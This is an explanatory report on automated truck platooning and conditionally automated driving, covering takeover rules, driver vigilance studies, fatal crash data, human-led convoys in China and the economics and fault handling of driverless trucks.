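| After 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not responded, begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, with hazard lights on |
| At the end | Stands still, in its lane or somewhere safer if it can get there, until someone drives it away |

During this manoeuvre, the car should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s². After a severe fault, it may begin to stop immediately instead of waiting 10 seconds.

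These figures determine how far ahead a planned takeover request must come. At 80 km/h, a car that waits 10 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² travels 222 metres before braking and 62 metres while braking, for a total of 284 metres. At 130 km/h, the total is about 524 metres.

Ten seconds would have been enough for at least 95% of Zhang's takeovers, but not for the slowest, and Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver would have needed much longer. This matters less because a late driver can still take over while the car is slowing down, and if the driver never responds, the car stops. Stopping in a motorway lane has its own dangers, but the rule does not make safety depend on how quickly a particular person reacts.

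If a collision is imminent, the system must brake as hard as necessary or steer around the obstacle without waiting for the driver. In the work-zone case, the system instead handed control to the driver just when the situation had become too hard for it to handle.

The United Nations text also requires the car to check that the driver is present and awake. The car must issue a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the belt. It must also detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within every 30 seconds. If it does not, it must warn the driver and, after 15 seconds at most, request a takeover. Taking hold of the wheel counts as a response to the request only if the system can also confirm that the driver is attentive, for example from where they are looking.

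The regulation also sets minimum gaps for heavy trucks. At 60 km/h, a truck must stay at least 2.4 seconds, or 40 metres, behind the vehicle ahead, compared with 1.6 seconds for a car. Above that speed, national rules on following distance apply. A level 3 truck following in a close platoon would therefore have to widen its gap before its driver could look away.

### Carmakers retreat from level 3

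Two of the best-known level 3 cars lost the feature in 2026, despite the higher speed limit. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in 2022 and brought it to the United States in late 2023. ArenaEV's *Mercedes-Benz pauses US L3 Drive Pilot to focus on new tech* reports that the company stopped offering it on its newest models, starting with the 2026 S-Class. BMW launched Personal Pilot L3 in March 2024 and dropped it from the revised 7 Series in spring 2026.

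BMW blamed limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. The option, which let drivers look away from the road, cost about €6,000 and worked only up to 60 km/h on motorways with separated carriageways. According to BMWBlog, it did not work in roadworks, at toll plazas, in rain or in wintry conditions below 3°C. In March 2026, BMW's research chief, Joachim Post, said that demand was too weak to make level 3 profitable, but that the company would return to it if a viable business model emerged (S&P Global, 2026).

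Similar economics led Daimler Trucks to skip level 3. Two German carmakers had tried selling level 3, and few of their customers wanted it at that price, though the two companies do not represent the whole world market.

Both companies turned instead to what the industry calls "level 2+", in which the system does more of the driving but the driver must keep watching. *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (electrive, 2026) reports BMW's move. Level 2+ is cheaper because the driver remains the safeguard against situations the system misreads, but the driver is no longer guaranteed 10 seconds to take over.

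### When the driver takes over in time and still crashes

In 2,031 of the driver takeovers that Wang and Zhou recorded in level 2 cars, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to a collision, assuming that neither vehicle changed speed, was shorter in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after they took control.

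Some of this is unavoidable, since braking takes time to slow a car that is already approaching another. But it means that a log showing the driver in control at the moment of impact is little evidence that the driver had a fair chance to avoid the crash, since a car at 80 km/h travels 27 metres in 1.2 seconds.

This problem arose on the night of 29 March 2025, when a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province, China, killing the three students inside. The car had been travelling at 116 km/h with its driver-assistance system switched on, and roadworks had changed the layout of the road.

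The published timeline comes from Xiaomi's data. According to the company's first statement, reported by Fortune (2025), the system had been on for less than 20 minutes and had issued alerts because the driver was apparently not holding the wheel. It then warned of an obstacle. According to KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*, the driver took over within a second, and the car hit the barrier about three seconds later at 97 km/h.

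The more detailed log in Gizmochina (2025) shows that at 10:44:25 pm the driver turned the wheel 22 degrees to the left and applied the brakes at 31%. A second later the brakes were at 38%, and the impact came between then and 10:44:28. The car therefore had between 30 and 90 metres left when the driver took over. Braking hard, at 8 m/s², it would have needed about 65 metres to stop. If the distance left was near the lower end of that range, even a perfect response might not have been enough.

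The driver reacted faster than any of Zhang's truck drivers but lacked the buffer, the time to understand a changed road and respond. At 116 km/h, a takeover request 10 seconds before the barrier would have come 322 metres from it.

Xiaomi's account is separate from the official investigation by authorities in the city of Tongling, which Shen described as still open when the company published its first data. That data can show when the driver touched the controls, but not whether the car should have detected the roadworks sooner, or whether Xiaomi had led drivers to expect that it would.

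The crash prompted regulators to act before such questions had clear answers. By July 2025, China was finalising stricter safety rules for driver-assistance systems, according to the OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025).

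## Keeping drivers able to intervene

The truck drivers in Zhang's study took over after at most eight minutes of not driving. A following driver on a freight route might sit behind the same trailer for hours and go weeks without having to intervene.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plant operators, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem with having people supervise automated systems. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which includes stepping in when the machine fails. The better the machine works, the less practice people get and the harder it is for them to stay alert. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changed. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need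 the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to act.

Applied to a following driver, the argument leads to predictions that experiments can check.

| | Prediction | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The driver looks at the road less and notices hazards later | Eye tracking, response times |
| Sleepiness | The driver gets sleepier than when driving by hand | Drivers' own ratings, brain activity |
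| Workload | The driver has too little to do, except in an emergency | Questionnaires, a second task |
| Skill | The driver drives worse by hand afterwards | Gaps and lane keeping after leaving the convoy |
| Trust | The driver relies on the system more than it deserves | Whether the driver steps in when the system errs |

Ordinary driving also makes people tired. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Human Factors Issues Related to Truck Platooning Operations* (2024) cites research that linked 18% of truck crashes in New Zealand to fatigue. Drivers in a convoy therefore have to be compared with drivers on a normal night, not with drivers who are always alert.

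### Sleepiness and workload in a simulator

In *Driver behaviour and driver experience of partial and fully automated truck platooning* (2017), Hjälmdahl, Krupenia and Thorslund had 24 truck drivers each make three 45-minute motorway drives in a Swedish simulator. One drive used ordinary cruise control at 82 km/h. In another, the truck kept itself 10 metres, or less than half a second, behind the truck in front while the driver steered. In the fully automated drive, the truck also steered, leaving the driver with nothing to do.

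On a nine-point scale, drivers rated themselves 1.4 points sleepier in the fully automated drive than with cruise control. Steering seemed to delay sleepiness but not prevent it. Every drive had light traffic, then heavy traffic, then fog, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of these conditions from the effect of time.

The workload results fit the prediction less well. Drivers reported the highest workload when they steered and the truck controlled the speed. On one questionnaire, this workload was significantly higher than in the fully automated drive, and the difference from cruise control fell just short of significance. In that drive they also made about eight more steering corrections a minute than with cruise control and wandered more within the lane. However, an objective test, which had them respond to signals at the edge of their vision, showed no difference in workload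 between the drives.

Some of the extra steering may have been caused by the trailer ahead rather than the automation. The drivers had an open road when using cruise control, but in both convoy drives a trailer 10 metres ahead blocked their view. Hjälmdahl and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which drivers steered more, and less accurately, at 15 metres or less from the vehicle ahead. They also suspect that the blocked view made the drivers in their study sleepier. If so, a longer gap would help with both the extra steering and the sleepiness.

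Hjälmdahl and colleagues also suggest that drivers in a convoy may overestimate how aware they are of the traffic, but the evidence for this is weak. They did not test awareness objectively, and they took higher scores to mean less trust on the trust scale but more awareness on the matching awareness scale. If higher scores meant less on both scales, the drivers actually felt less aware in the convoy.

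### One intervention every 2,000 km

The results of EDDI, the German trial, seem to contradict those from the simulator. Between August and December 2018, ten professional drivers ran two linked trucks at night between Munich and Nuremberg, at gaps of 15 to 21 metres. The trial covered 35,000 km, and the drivers overrode the system only once every 2,000 km (Deutsche Bahn, *EDDI Elektronische Deichsel*, 2019). That was "much less than expected" (Cullen, *Truck Platooning Pilot in Germany Deemed Runaway Success*, 2019). The second truck copied the first truck's steering, but the driver of the second truck had to keep both hands on the wheel (MAN Truck & Bus, *EDDI Elektronische Deichsel*).

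Researchers from Fresenius University of Applied Sciences measured the drivers' brain activity and eye movements. They found no systematic difference in either driver's brain activity between platooning and normal driving. The drivers also looked at the windscreen, mirrors and display about as often as usual. The lead driver tended to check the instruments more, probably because the instruments were the best source of information about the truck behind.

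EDDI differed from the simulator mainly in that its drivers never platooned for long. The permit required them to separate at motorway interchanges, before roadworks, on steep slopes and in dense traffic. On an average trip, they separated four times as planned and twice more because of radio problems. They platooned for about 73 km, or 55 minutes at 80 km/h, so a typical spell lasted around eight minutes. No spell lasted more than 30 minutes.

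For every time a driver overrode the system, the convoy separated at least 80 times for other reasons. The low override rate shows that the system rarely surprised its drivers, but the frequent separations still gave them plenty of practice at driving. EDDI never tested the long, uneventful spells that worried Bainbridge. MAN Truck & Bus' *Platooning in the logistics industry* reports that the researchers recommended further work with longer periods in a platoon.

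### One intervention every 2 km

Drivers intervened about a thousand times as often in northern Norway. In *Operational and Infrastructure Readiness for Semi-Automated Truck Platoons on Rural Roads*, Log, Eitrheim and colleagues (2023) followed three trucks over 380 km of rural road with mountain passes, hairpin bends and narrow tunnels. The drivers steered, the trucks kept about 40 to 60 metres apart, and the system did not use direct radio messages between them. One following driver intervened 1.1 times a minute and the other 0.5 times a minute, or once every 2 km at 60 km/h.

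Log and colleagues counted movements of the drivers' hands and feet on video, so their total probably includes small adjustments that EDDI ignored. But these drivers also had far more to do because of the road. In sharp bends the sensors stopped detecting the truck ahead, and the following truck accelerated as if the road were clear. When the sensors detected the trailer again, it was too close, so the truck braked hard. This startled the drivers at first, but later they held a foot over the brake before a bend or switched the system off.

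The system's mistakes kept the drivers involved, as expected from Bainbridge's argument. Each driver also had a passenger to talk to, who may have helped keep them alert.

Even when alert, the drivers did not always intervene. On one climb, the third truck shifted into such a bad gear that it almost stalled, and its driver let it happen out of curiosity. Both following drivers said they were sceptical about using the system on slippery roads, yet one left it on when the road turned sleety. Drivers' stated trust in a system therefore does not reliably predict when they will intervene.

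Drivers' opinions can change quickly. After a single session, Hjälmdahl's drivers trusted both kinds of convoy less than cruise control. EDDI's drivers had serious doubts at first, but lost them during training and were soon asking for gaps shorter than 15 metres. Nine of the ten would use the system if their employer offered it. They had seen it work night after night, but mostly in good conditions, and the permit did not allow them to platoon on a wet road.

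The drivers wanted shorter gaps partly because fewer cars cut in. FHWA observed a similar pattern when car drivers in a simulator joined a motorway beside three platooning trucks. None merged between the trucks at a gap of 0.6 seconds, compared with 58% at 0.9 seconds and 67% at 1.2 seconds, although the effect of the gap was not statistically significant. A shorter gap may therefore make the following driver's job more monotonous and leave less time to react.

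### Following too closely after the convoy ends

The clearest change in how people drive by hand after a convoy is that they follow the car ahead more closely. In a German simulator experiment, 19 people followed a car by hand for 12 km, travelled 33 km in an automated convoy with gaps of 0.3 seconds, and then drove another 12 km by hand. Their average gap fell from 2.7 seconds before the convoy to 2.1 seconds after it. Some drivers followed at only 0.5 seconds, which would be 11 metres at 80 km/h. The effect wore off after about 10 km.

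Another 22 people drove the whole way by hand. Their gaps grew over time, so tiredness does not explain why the first group followed more closely. Both groups wandered more in their lane towards the end, so the convoy seems to have changed how closely people followed but not how well they steered.

These drivers were students and university employees in cars, but EDDI found the same effect among professional truck drivers. After a quarter of its runs, drivers kept a shorter gap than they had before the run. They took an average of 12 minutes, or about 16 km at 80 km/h, to return to the legal 50 metres. During that time they drove without the radio link and automatic braking response that had made the short gap acceptable.

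Zhang's truck drivers returned to their preferred gap within about a minute and a half. They had spent much less time in the platoon than the 20 minutes in the German simulator, and had followed at more than twice the gap. These differences do not explain why Zhang's results differ from EDDI's, since gaps and typical platooning times were similar in both. But the effect appeared in only a minority of EDDI's runs, and Zhang's average could include a few drivers who recovered slowly.

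In another simulator experiment, people driving manually followed the vehicle ahead more closely after the automated system had kept a shorter gap. The effect was the same whether they had been supervising the system or free to look away, and they did not seem to notice the change. Requiring drivers to supervise is therefore unlikely to prevent this effect.

### Steering, and seeing past the trailer

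Leaving the steering to drivers is the simplest way to keep them involved. Hjälmdahl's results suggest that steering delays sleepiness but is hard work 10 metres behind a trailer. It may be easier at longer gaps, since HelmUK's drivers steered at 19 metres and reported only a small increase in workload. Steering in ENSEMBLE's supported platoon, with its gap of about 33 metres, should be easier still.

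Another remedy is to show the following driver what the lead driver can see. In Norway, one driver found it uncomfortable to be close behind another truck in a tunnel because he could not see what was coming towards him. A video feed from the lead truck could fix this, and in theory would also give the following driver more time to react. In the earlier braking example, with a gap of 0.8 seconds, the following driver had 0.43 seconds to react after the leader braked. If both drivers saw a hazard at the same moment and the lead driver took 1.5 seconds to brake, the following driver would have about 1.9 seconds. The following driver gains this extra time only if he or she is watching the screen and the lead truck does not brake automatically before its driver does.

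*In-Vehicle Human–Machine Interface to Support Drivers in Conditionally Automated Platooning* (Hager, Sabry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a test of such a view. Drivers were less anxious at short gaps when they had it, judging by their breathing and skin conductance. Lower anxiety may make the job more bearable, but it does not mean drivers will notice a hazard sooner.

### Displays that calm drivers without speeding them up

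Hager and colleagues tested their own simpler display with 50 licensed drivers in a moving simulator. The display showed whether the vehicles were linked and how many metres apart they were. Participants followed an automated vehicle at 80 km/h with a gap of 10 metres. At an unpredictable moment, the lead vehicle braked and the link broke, so participants had to take over.

With the display switched off, participants intervened 80% more often while the platoon was still working normally. Hager and colleagues consider the fewer interventions with the display an improvement, because unnecessary braking disturbs a convoy. But participants with the display did not respond measurably faster when they had to brake, and more of them crashed.

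| Braking by the lead vehicle | Crashed with the display | Crashed without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 39% | 20% |
| 4 m/s² | 45% | 27% |
| 6 m/s² | 33% | 18% |

The difference in crashes was not statistically significant. The order of the trials also affected the number of crashes, and Hager and colleagues could not fully separate this from the effect of the display. The results are still a reason for caution, because a display that reassures drivers will reduce needless interventions but could also make drivers less ready to intervene when necessary.

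The task was nearly impossible anyway, because a driver 10 metres behind at 80 km/h has to start braking within 0.45 seconds of the leader to avoid a collision, assuming both vehicles brake equally hard until they stop. A display that only starts to help once the leader is braking can't make up for so short a gap.

Hager's display did not announce the platoon's next manoeuvre, and one that did could warn drivers earlier. In an earlier simulator experiment by Friedrichs and colleagues, summarised by Hager and colleagues, two other displays helped truck drivers anticipate hazards and reduced crashes. That simulator did not move, so its drivers may have behaved less realistically, but the contrast with Hager's display suggests that what a display shows matters.

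In Norway, the drivers did the same job by discussing speeds and settings over the radio, and they suggested keeping a phone call open for the whole trip. They also wanted a sound to warn them when the sensors lost the truck ahead, so that the resulting burst of acceleration would not startle them.

### Cameras that watch the driver

Most of the evidence on monitoring comes from cars. Many level 2 cars check that the driver is holding the wheel, while some newer ones allow hands-free driving and use a camera to check where the driver is looking. VDA's *Level 2 hands-off* (2023), a study commissioned by the German car industry's association, compared the two approaches on roads around Munich and in four simulator experiments.

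Drivers monitored by a camera watched the road at least as much as drivers who had to hold the wheel, and they did not take longer to intervene when the system reached its limits. Hands-free driving alone did not lead to more misuse, though this depended on how well the monitoring worked. Some drivers misunderstood the system's signals, which could stop them from intervening successfully.

These results suggest that checking a driver's eyes is at least as useful as checking their hands. They do not show that either method keeps people as attentive as they are when driving manually, because the main comparison was between two kinds of supervised automation. The industry that paid for the study wanted to know whether it could sell hands-free systems in Germany, where the rules did not yet allow them.

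Cameras have a further limitation in a platoon, where a following driver can look straight ahead, as required, and see only the back of a trailer. The camera can detect that a driver has fallen asleep or is reading a phone, but not whether the driver has noticed the roadworks half a kilometre away.

Supervised systems have not clearly reduced crashes either. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, reported little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes in the Nissan and BMW cars it had studied. Such cars often also have automatic emergency braking, so a low crash rate alone would not show that partial automation was helping. Platoons would have the same problem, because a truck's emergency brakes can prevent a collision even if its driver is not paying attention.

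### Training and time limits

Within a few hours, the Norwegian drivers learned where their system failed, because it failed in almost every sharp bend. A driver with a more reliable system may never see it fail, so an instructor would have to stage the failures in a simulator or on a test track. This illustrates Bainbridge's point that good automation needs more training.

There is little direct evidence on how well such training works for truck drivers. *Human Factors in ADAS and ADS-equipped CMVs* (2024), from the US truck-safety regulator FMCSA, describes plans to test a programme against distraction and to study drivers of level 2 and level 3 trucks in simulators. The plans call for 100 participants in all, whom FMCSA was still recruiting in April 2024.

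EDDI's researchers recommended teaching drivers about the habit of following too closely after driving in a platoon, and suggested an alarm that sounds if the gap is too short. The alarm is probably more dependable, since drivers do not seem to notice that they are following too closely.

A limit on time in the platoon would address sleepiness and lack of practice more directly. Half an hour would be a reasonable first guess, given Bainbridge's figure and the rise in sleepiness during Hjälmdahl's 45-minute drives. EDDI's drivers platooned for shorter spells and stayed alert, but the trial had no longer spells for comparison, so it is unclear whether the shorter spells were the reason.

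Separating the trucks once every half hour would cancel only about a fifth of a following truck's fuel saving. Deutsche Bahn estimates that each separation used about 0.1 litres. In half an hour at 80 km/h, a following truck that normally burns 34 litres per 100 km and saves 3.5% in the platoon would save about 0.48 litres.

Safety during the break is a bigger concern. If drivers platooned for 30 minutes and then drove by hand for 10, those who follow too closely for 12 minutes after leaving a platoon would do so for the entire break. Adaptive cruise control could keep a safe gap for them, but they would then get no practice at judging it themselves.

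## Running trucks with nobody at the wheel

Hauliers can avoid the problem of bored, sleepy drivers in the following trucks by removing those drivers. They can keep a driver in only the first truck, as in a 1+N convoy, or let each truck drive itself with no leader.

The cost formula used earlier for ENSEMBLE's designs, applied to American figures, gives savings of up to 35.2% of running costs with one driver for five trucks and up to 44.0% with no drivers. Keeping the lead driver therefore reduces the saving by 8.8 percentage points, or about $17,700 a year for each truck at average American mileage. That expense is worthwhile only if the lead driver does something useful that the trucks can't do themselves.

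### One driver for five trucks

Chinese companies have taken up the convoy design most actively. In January 2025 Pony.ai, which develops driverless taxis and trucks, announced that it had permission to test unmanned trucks behind a manned one on the expressway between Beijing, Tianjin and Tanggu. The permission was the first of its kind in China, according to Xinhua's *Chinese firm launches expressway unmanned truck platoon self-driving testing* (2025). Pony.ai's trucks had already driven over 45,000 km autonomously on this route, carrying freight. Gasgoo's *Pony.ai approved for autonomous truck platooning test with empty driver's seat* (2025) describes the permit more narrowly, as covering trucks with an empty driver's seat, where a safety officer could still ride in the passenger seat.

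The truck maker SANY builds trucks with Pony.ai for a "1+4" convoy of five trucks with one driver. SANY (2025) estimates from pilot runs that the convoy will cut freight costs per kilometre by 29% and raise operating profit by 195%. *Pony.ai Announces Gen-4 Autonomous Truck Lineup* gives the same figures as projections relative to "traditional freight".

A 29% saving is plausible. If it came entirely from wages and the equipment were free, drivers would have to account for about 36% of the original cost, which is close to the French figure. But the trucks are also battery-electric, so if "traditional freight" means diesel trucks, part of the saving could come from cheaper energy rather than convoys.

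The profit figure is more doubtful. If the price of freight stays the same, a 29% cost cut raises profit by 195% only for a haulier that starts with a margin of about 13%. General American truckload carriers earn far less, though Chinese margins may differ. Customers would probably also demand lower prices once several hauliers had the same trucks.

According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), KargoBot, another Chinese company, claims its convoys could cut labour costs by up to 83% and energy costs by 10%. Saving 83% of wages would require one driver for every six trucks. The claimed energy saving is larger than any Transport Canada measured for a whole platoon with standard trailers.

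### Yangshan port

The longest-running Chinese operation carries containers over the 32 km Donghai Bridge between Yangshan, Shanghai's deep-water port, and a depot on the mainland. Its operator, Utopilot, introduced driverless trucks in stages, according to the Lin-gang government's *Smart heavy trucks used in unmanned self-driving tests* (2022). First, two trucks drove in formation with safety staff aboard. Utopilot then drove over 4,000 km unmanned on the bridge. Finally, it tested five trucks together on a closed site, with nobody in the middle three.

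According to the notice, such convoys are expected to save at least 80% of labour costs. With people in the first and last trucks, the saving would be only 60%, so to reach 80% Utopilot would have to run the last truck with nobody in it as well.

*Utopilot completes 7 million km of commercial autonomous trucking in Yangshan*, a later, undated notice from the Lin-gang government, says that five trucks drove 7 million km and moved about 230,000 standard containers in four years. Each truck would have had to cover about 960 km a day, or 40 km/h around the clock with no stops for loading, so the total probably belongs to a larger fleet. Most of those kilometres were not driverless, since the trucks began work in November 2019 and Utopilot planned to start unmanned commercial runs only in 2023.

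The port has since become busier. Human-led convoys there carry more than 200,000 standard containers a year, according to a *Communications Engineering* paper cited in Pakistan Times' *China Tests AI-Powered Truck Convoys With One Driver Leading Multiple Vehicles*. If each truck carries two containers, that is about 270 loaded trips a day. This is good evidence that human-led convoys can do regular work on a short, familiar route, but weaker evidence that they can do it on a motorway, where the traffic and the route change more.

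Most other convoys are at an earlier stage. In August 2026 the truck maker Geely Farizon and its partner Trunk Technology tested one leader and four followers at a highway test site in Shandong. In the United States, the defence company Kratos still had a safety rider aboard for its 2026 run, so it could test the equipment but not the wage savings.

### What a lead driver can do for the fourth truck

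Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning*, argue that convoys should keep a human leader for the foreseeable future. Driverless trucks cope well with ordinary motorway driving, but less well with unusual roadworks, debris, snow-covered lane markings and erratic drivers. A professional driver in the lead truck can interpret such situations from experience, which also benefits the trucks behind. The driver is also there to deal with problems in remote areas, where radio coverage is poor and help may take hours to arrive. Other road users may accept driverless trucks more readily if they can see a person in the truck at the front.

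The paper begins with 53 serious truck crashes in North America between 2021 and 2026. Truck drivers' mistakes caused 31 of them, and other vehicles caused 13. These figures support automation better than they support keeping a driver, because a lead driver could also make several of the same mistakes, such as speeding, driving while tired and following too closely. A convoy of five trucks has one driver instead of five, but that driver's mistake could involve all five trucks.

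How much the leader can help depends on where the problem is. If trucks 16.5 metres long drive 1.5 seconds apart at 80 km/h, the front of the fourth truck is about 150 metres behind the front of the first and passes any given point 6.7 seconds later.

This distance is useful when there is a problem on the road ahead. If the leader sees a flooded lane and slows down, the fourth truck receives the warning long before it reaches the water. The leader can also decide to wait out a snowstorm, which may be the most valuable decision of the trip.

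The leader can do very little about a problem that begins in those 6.7 seconds. A car may cut in front of the fourth truck, or a load may fall from a vehicle in the next lane. The leader's mirrors mostly show the leader's own trailer, and somebody driving at 80 km/h can't safely study a camera feed from the fourth truck, so that truck has to detect the hazard and brake on its own.

Changing lanes is difficult because the leader can find a space for one truck, but four trucks at these gaps stretch for about 166 metres, and SANY's five would take up about 216. *A Novel Path Planning Algorithm for Truck Platooning Using V2V Communication* explains that platoons usually have only three or four trucks because longer ones endanger the vehicles around them. Each follower has to check the next lane with its own sensors and may have to stay behind if a car is there.

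Winter driving only partly justifies keeping a driver in the lead truck. That driver may recognise black ice that a computer misses, but can't brake or steer the fourth truck when it starts to slide. On the Norwegian mountain roads, the drivers of the following trucks had to step in when the sensors lost the truck ahead, which a lead driver could not have done for them.

The leader can also cause trouble. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Safety-Aware Human-Lead Vehicle Platooning by Proactively Reacting to Uncertain Human Behaving*, point out that human leaders sometimes overreact to traffic and sometimes respond late. An overreaction spreads along the convoy as a change of speed, and a late response ends in hard braking. Hu's team, which has worked on human-led convoys at Yangshan with the carmaker SAIC, designed a controller that tries to predict what the leader will do. It estimates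 the leader's next acceleration as

acceleration = β × (preferred speed − current speed) + random variation

where β is how strongly the driver corrects the speed, and the preferred speed depends on the distance to the vehicle in front of the leader. The random part grows with the square root of the speed. From this the computer builds a tree of possible futures, each with a probability, and chooses one course of action for the follower that does reasonably well across all of them. It adds a heavy penalty for futures in which the gap error becomes too large, so that unlikely but dangerous ones still count.

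In simulations, the controller improved a measure of safety in hard braking by 7.76% and a measure of how safe the convoy would feel in uneven traffic by 19.17%. The gains are modest, but the method addresses a weakness in the case for a human leader, since followers that copy a person faithfully will also copy that person's mistakes.

Lu and colleagues' most practical argument is that a truck could begin by following a leader, use the same sensors and software to learn to drive alone, and later do without the leader. This avoids paying for equipment that works only in convoys. But a follower must already handle cut-ins, lane changes and its own faults. As it becomes more capable of handling these, the leader adds less beyond judgement about the road ahead and a person to help when something breaks.

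### A model of trust between the leader and the followers

A following truck that can predict its leader could also keep a longer gap behind a bad driver. *Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning* (Li, Yu and Lu, 2026) models this as trust in both directions. The driver's trust in the followers is an attitude, while the followers' "trust" in the driver is a reliability score that a computer calculates from how steadily the driver drives, whether they obey traffic rules, and whether they adapt sensibly to conditions such as rain.

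Both kinds of trust run from 0 to 1. The follower's score T sets the gap it aims for:

gap = shortest gap × [1 + 0.5 × (1 − T)]

The shortest gap is one second, or 27.8 metres at 100 km/h. With full trust the follower aims for that, and with none it aims for 41.7 metres. The driver, meanwhile, expects a gap of about 1.1 seconds and judges the follower by how far it departs from this:

driver's rating = 1 − 2 × [(gap − expected gap) / expected gap]²

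A follower that stays too far back therefore loses the driver's trust just as one that comes too close does. The driver's trust then affects how well the driver drives:

driving quality = 0.5 + 0.5 × driver's trust

At each step, both trust values become 80% of their old level plus 20% of the latest rating. This completes a feedback loop in which bad driving widens the gap, the wider gap annoys the driver, and the annoyed driver drives worse.

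Li and colleagues simulated a leader who drove badly for half a second. The follower's score fell to about 0.3 and the gap grew from about 28 metres to 37 or 38 before both recovered.

These settings made that result almost inevitable. Even if the driver had no trust, driving quality would fall only to 0.5, and the gap would settle at 1.25 seconds. By the second equation, a driver who expected 1.1 seconds would still rate that gap at 0.96, and trust would recover. The lasting downward spiral that makes the idea worrying can't happen at these values, so the simulation provides little evidence about whether it could happen on a road.

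The simulated gap is also only a target. A real truck braking at 5 m/s² would fall back about 0.6 metres in half a second and would need two seconds to widen the gap by 10 metres. A computer that widens the gap only after detecting bad driving may therefore be too late for that mistake, though it could still prepare for the next one.

The assumption that most needs testing is that a trusting driver drives better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some people may become less vigilant when they relax, and experiments with automated driving give good reason to expect this. If so, the follower could be closest when the lead driver is paying the least attention.

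### Trucks that drive alone

A truck with no lead vehicle to follow has to handle the road ahead as well as its own safety. In 2025 the American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in self-driving trucks. Lu and colleagues describe this as the first fully autonomous commercial service with heavy trucks on public roads. Aurora later expanded to Phoenix and to a route between Fort Worth and El Paso.

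A "driverless" truck may still have someone in the driver's seat. Aurora launched its service with empty cabs, but within weeks the truck maker Paccar asked it to put a person back in the driver's seat. Aurora agreed in May 2025 but said this observer would not drive. It planned to stop using observers in 2026 by using trucks from another manufacturer, International.

The other companies were at different stages.

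| Company | What it does | Who was in the cab |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Hauls freight on motorways in Texas and beyond | Nobody at launch, then an observer from May 2025 |
| Kodiak | Supplies trucks that carry sand for oil drilling in the Permian Basin | Nobody on private roads; safety drivers on motorways in 2025 |
| Volvo | Builds trucks for other companies' driving systems and runs them with freight partners | Safety drivers when its Texas service began |
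| Waabi | Put its driving system into Volvo's autonomous truck in October 2025 | Safety drivers during testing |

In early 2026, Aurora announced plans for more than 200 driverless trucks. Pony.ai expects to have 500 to 1,000 of its new trucks in China within two to three years, according to *Scaling Autonomous Freight* (2026), the company's own account of its business. These trucks can drive alone or in convoy. Daimler, which gave up on platooning in 2019, aims to launch its driverless trucks in 2027. Such plans are often delayed, and the American start-ups Starsky, Embark and TuSimple all closed before building a lasting driverless business.

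Aurora had driven more than 100,000 driverless miles by the time it opened its El Paso route. An average American truck covers about that distance in 14 months. Even if there were no serious crashes, that distance is only enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about three serious crashes per 100,000 miles.

Judging the risk of deaths requires much longer distances. If an ordinary truck has a fatal crash every 70 million miles, driverless trucks would need to cover about 210 million miles without a fatal crash to show with the same confidence that they are no worse. That would take a fleet of 200 trucks, each covering 200,000 miles a year, more than five years. Lu and colleagues suggest that convoys could gather experience more safely in the meantime, but following a human leader is easier than driving alone, so those miles should count for less.

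### Driving through the night

A driverless truck also needs no rest breaks. American rules let a truck driver drive for 11 hours and then require 10 hours off. In early 2026 Aurora validated a 1,000-mile route. At an average of 60 miles an hour, the truck would take just under 17 hours to cover it, while a person driving alone would take about 27, including rest. Two drivers taking turns could match the truck's time, but the haulier would have to pay both.

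Aurora expects 30 trucks hauling sand in the Permian Basin to work more than 20 hours a day. Running that long instead of 11 hours could nearly double the miles each truck covers. If trucks and trailers lasted as many years as before, their average cost would drop from 40.4 cents a mile to about 22, reducing the total cost by 7.8%.

A truck that runs more hours a day will last fewer years. Pony.ai designs its new heavy truck for 20,000 hours of work, which is five years at 11 hours a day but less than three at 20. The haulier still saves interest by earning back the truck's price sooner, and quicker deliveries may be worth more to customers.

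This advantage over convoys is bigger than the saving on the lead driver's wage. When the lead driver of a 1+4 convoy stops to sleep, the other four trucks must stop too. The haulier could station fresh drivers at depots along the route, which would fit ENSEMBLE's plan for runs of up to about four hours. But the haulier would then need enough convoys to keep those drivers busy, and each late convoy would leave a driver waiting.

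### From a fault to a safe stop

With nobody in the cab, the truck has to deal with its own failures. The process goes roughly like this:

1. The truck detects the fault. Its computers continually check the equipment, for instance by comparing the braking they ordered with how quickly the truck slows.
2. Backup equipment takes over. SANY and Pony.ai duplicate six systems: steering, braking, communication, power, computing and sensing.
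3. The computer decides how far it can safely continue. A dirty camera may allow the truck to reach the next depot, while a failed brake circuit may not.
4. A truck in a convoy warns the others by radio and opens the gap. If it has to stop, the trucks behind it must pass it, drive on alone or stop too.
5. If it can't continue, the truck carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre. It slows down, switches on its hazard lights and stops in the safest place it can reach.
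6. Remote staff find out what has happened and send somebody to the truck.

The backup equipment has to work for longer than it would with a driver aboard. Under UN Regulation 157, a level 3 car normally waits at least 10 seconds for its driver to take over and then stops. A driverless truck may need to reach an exit to avoid stopping on a motorway. If the exit is 5 km away and the truck slows to 60 km/h, its backup brakes and steering must last for five minutes.

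A convoy complicates the fourth step. If the third of five trucks stops, the fourth and fifth can no longer follow the leader. Trucks that can also drive alone, like Pony.ai's, could pass the stopped truck. ENSEMBLE's design allowed for followers that can't do this, and they would have to stop as well. One fault could then leave three trucks standing on the motorway while the lead driver carried on with the second truck. The lead driver couldn't turn round on the motorway, and at 80 km/h would be more than a kilometre away within a minute.

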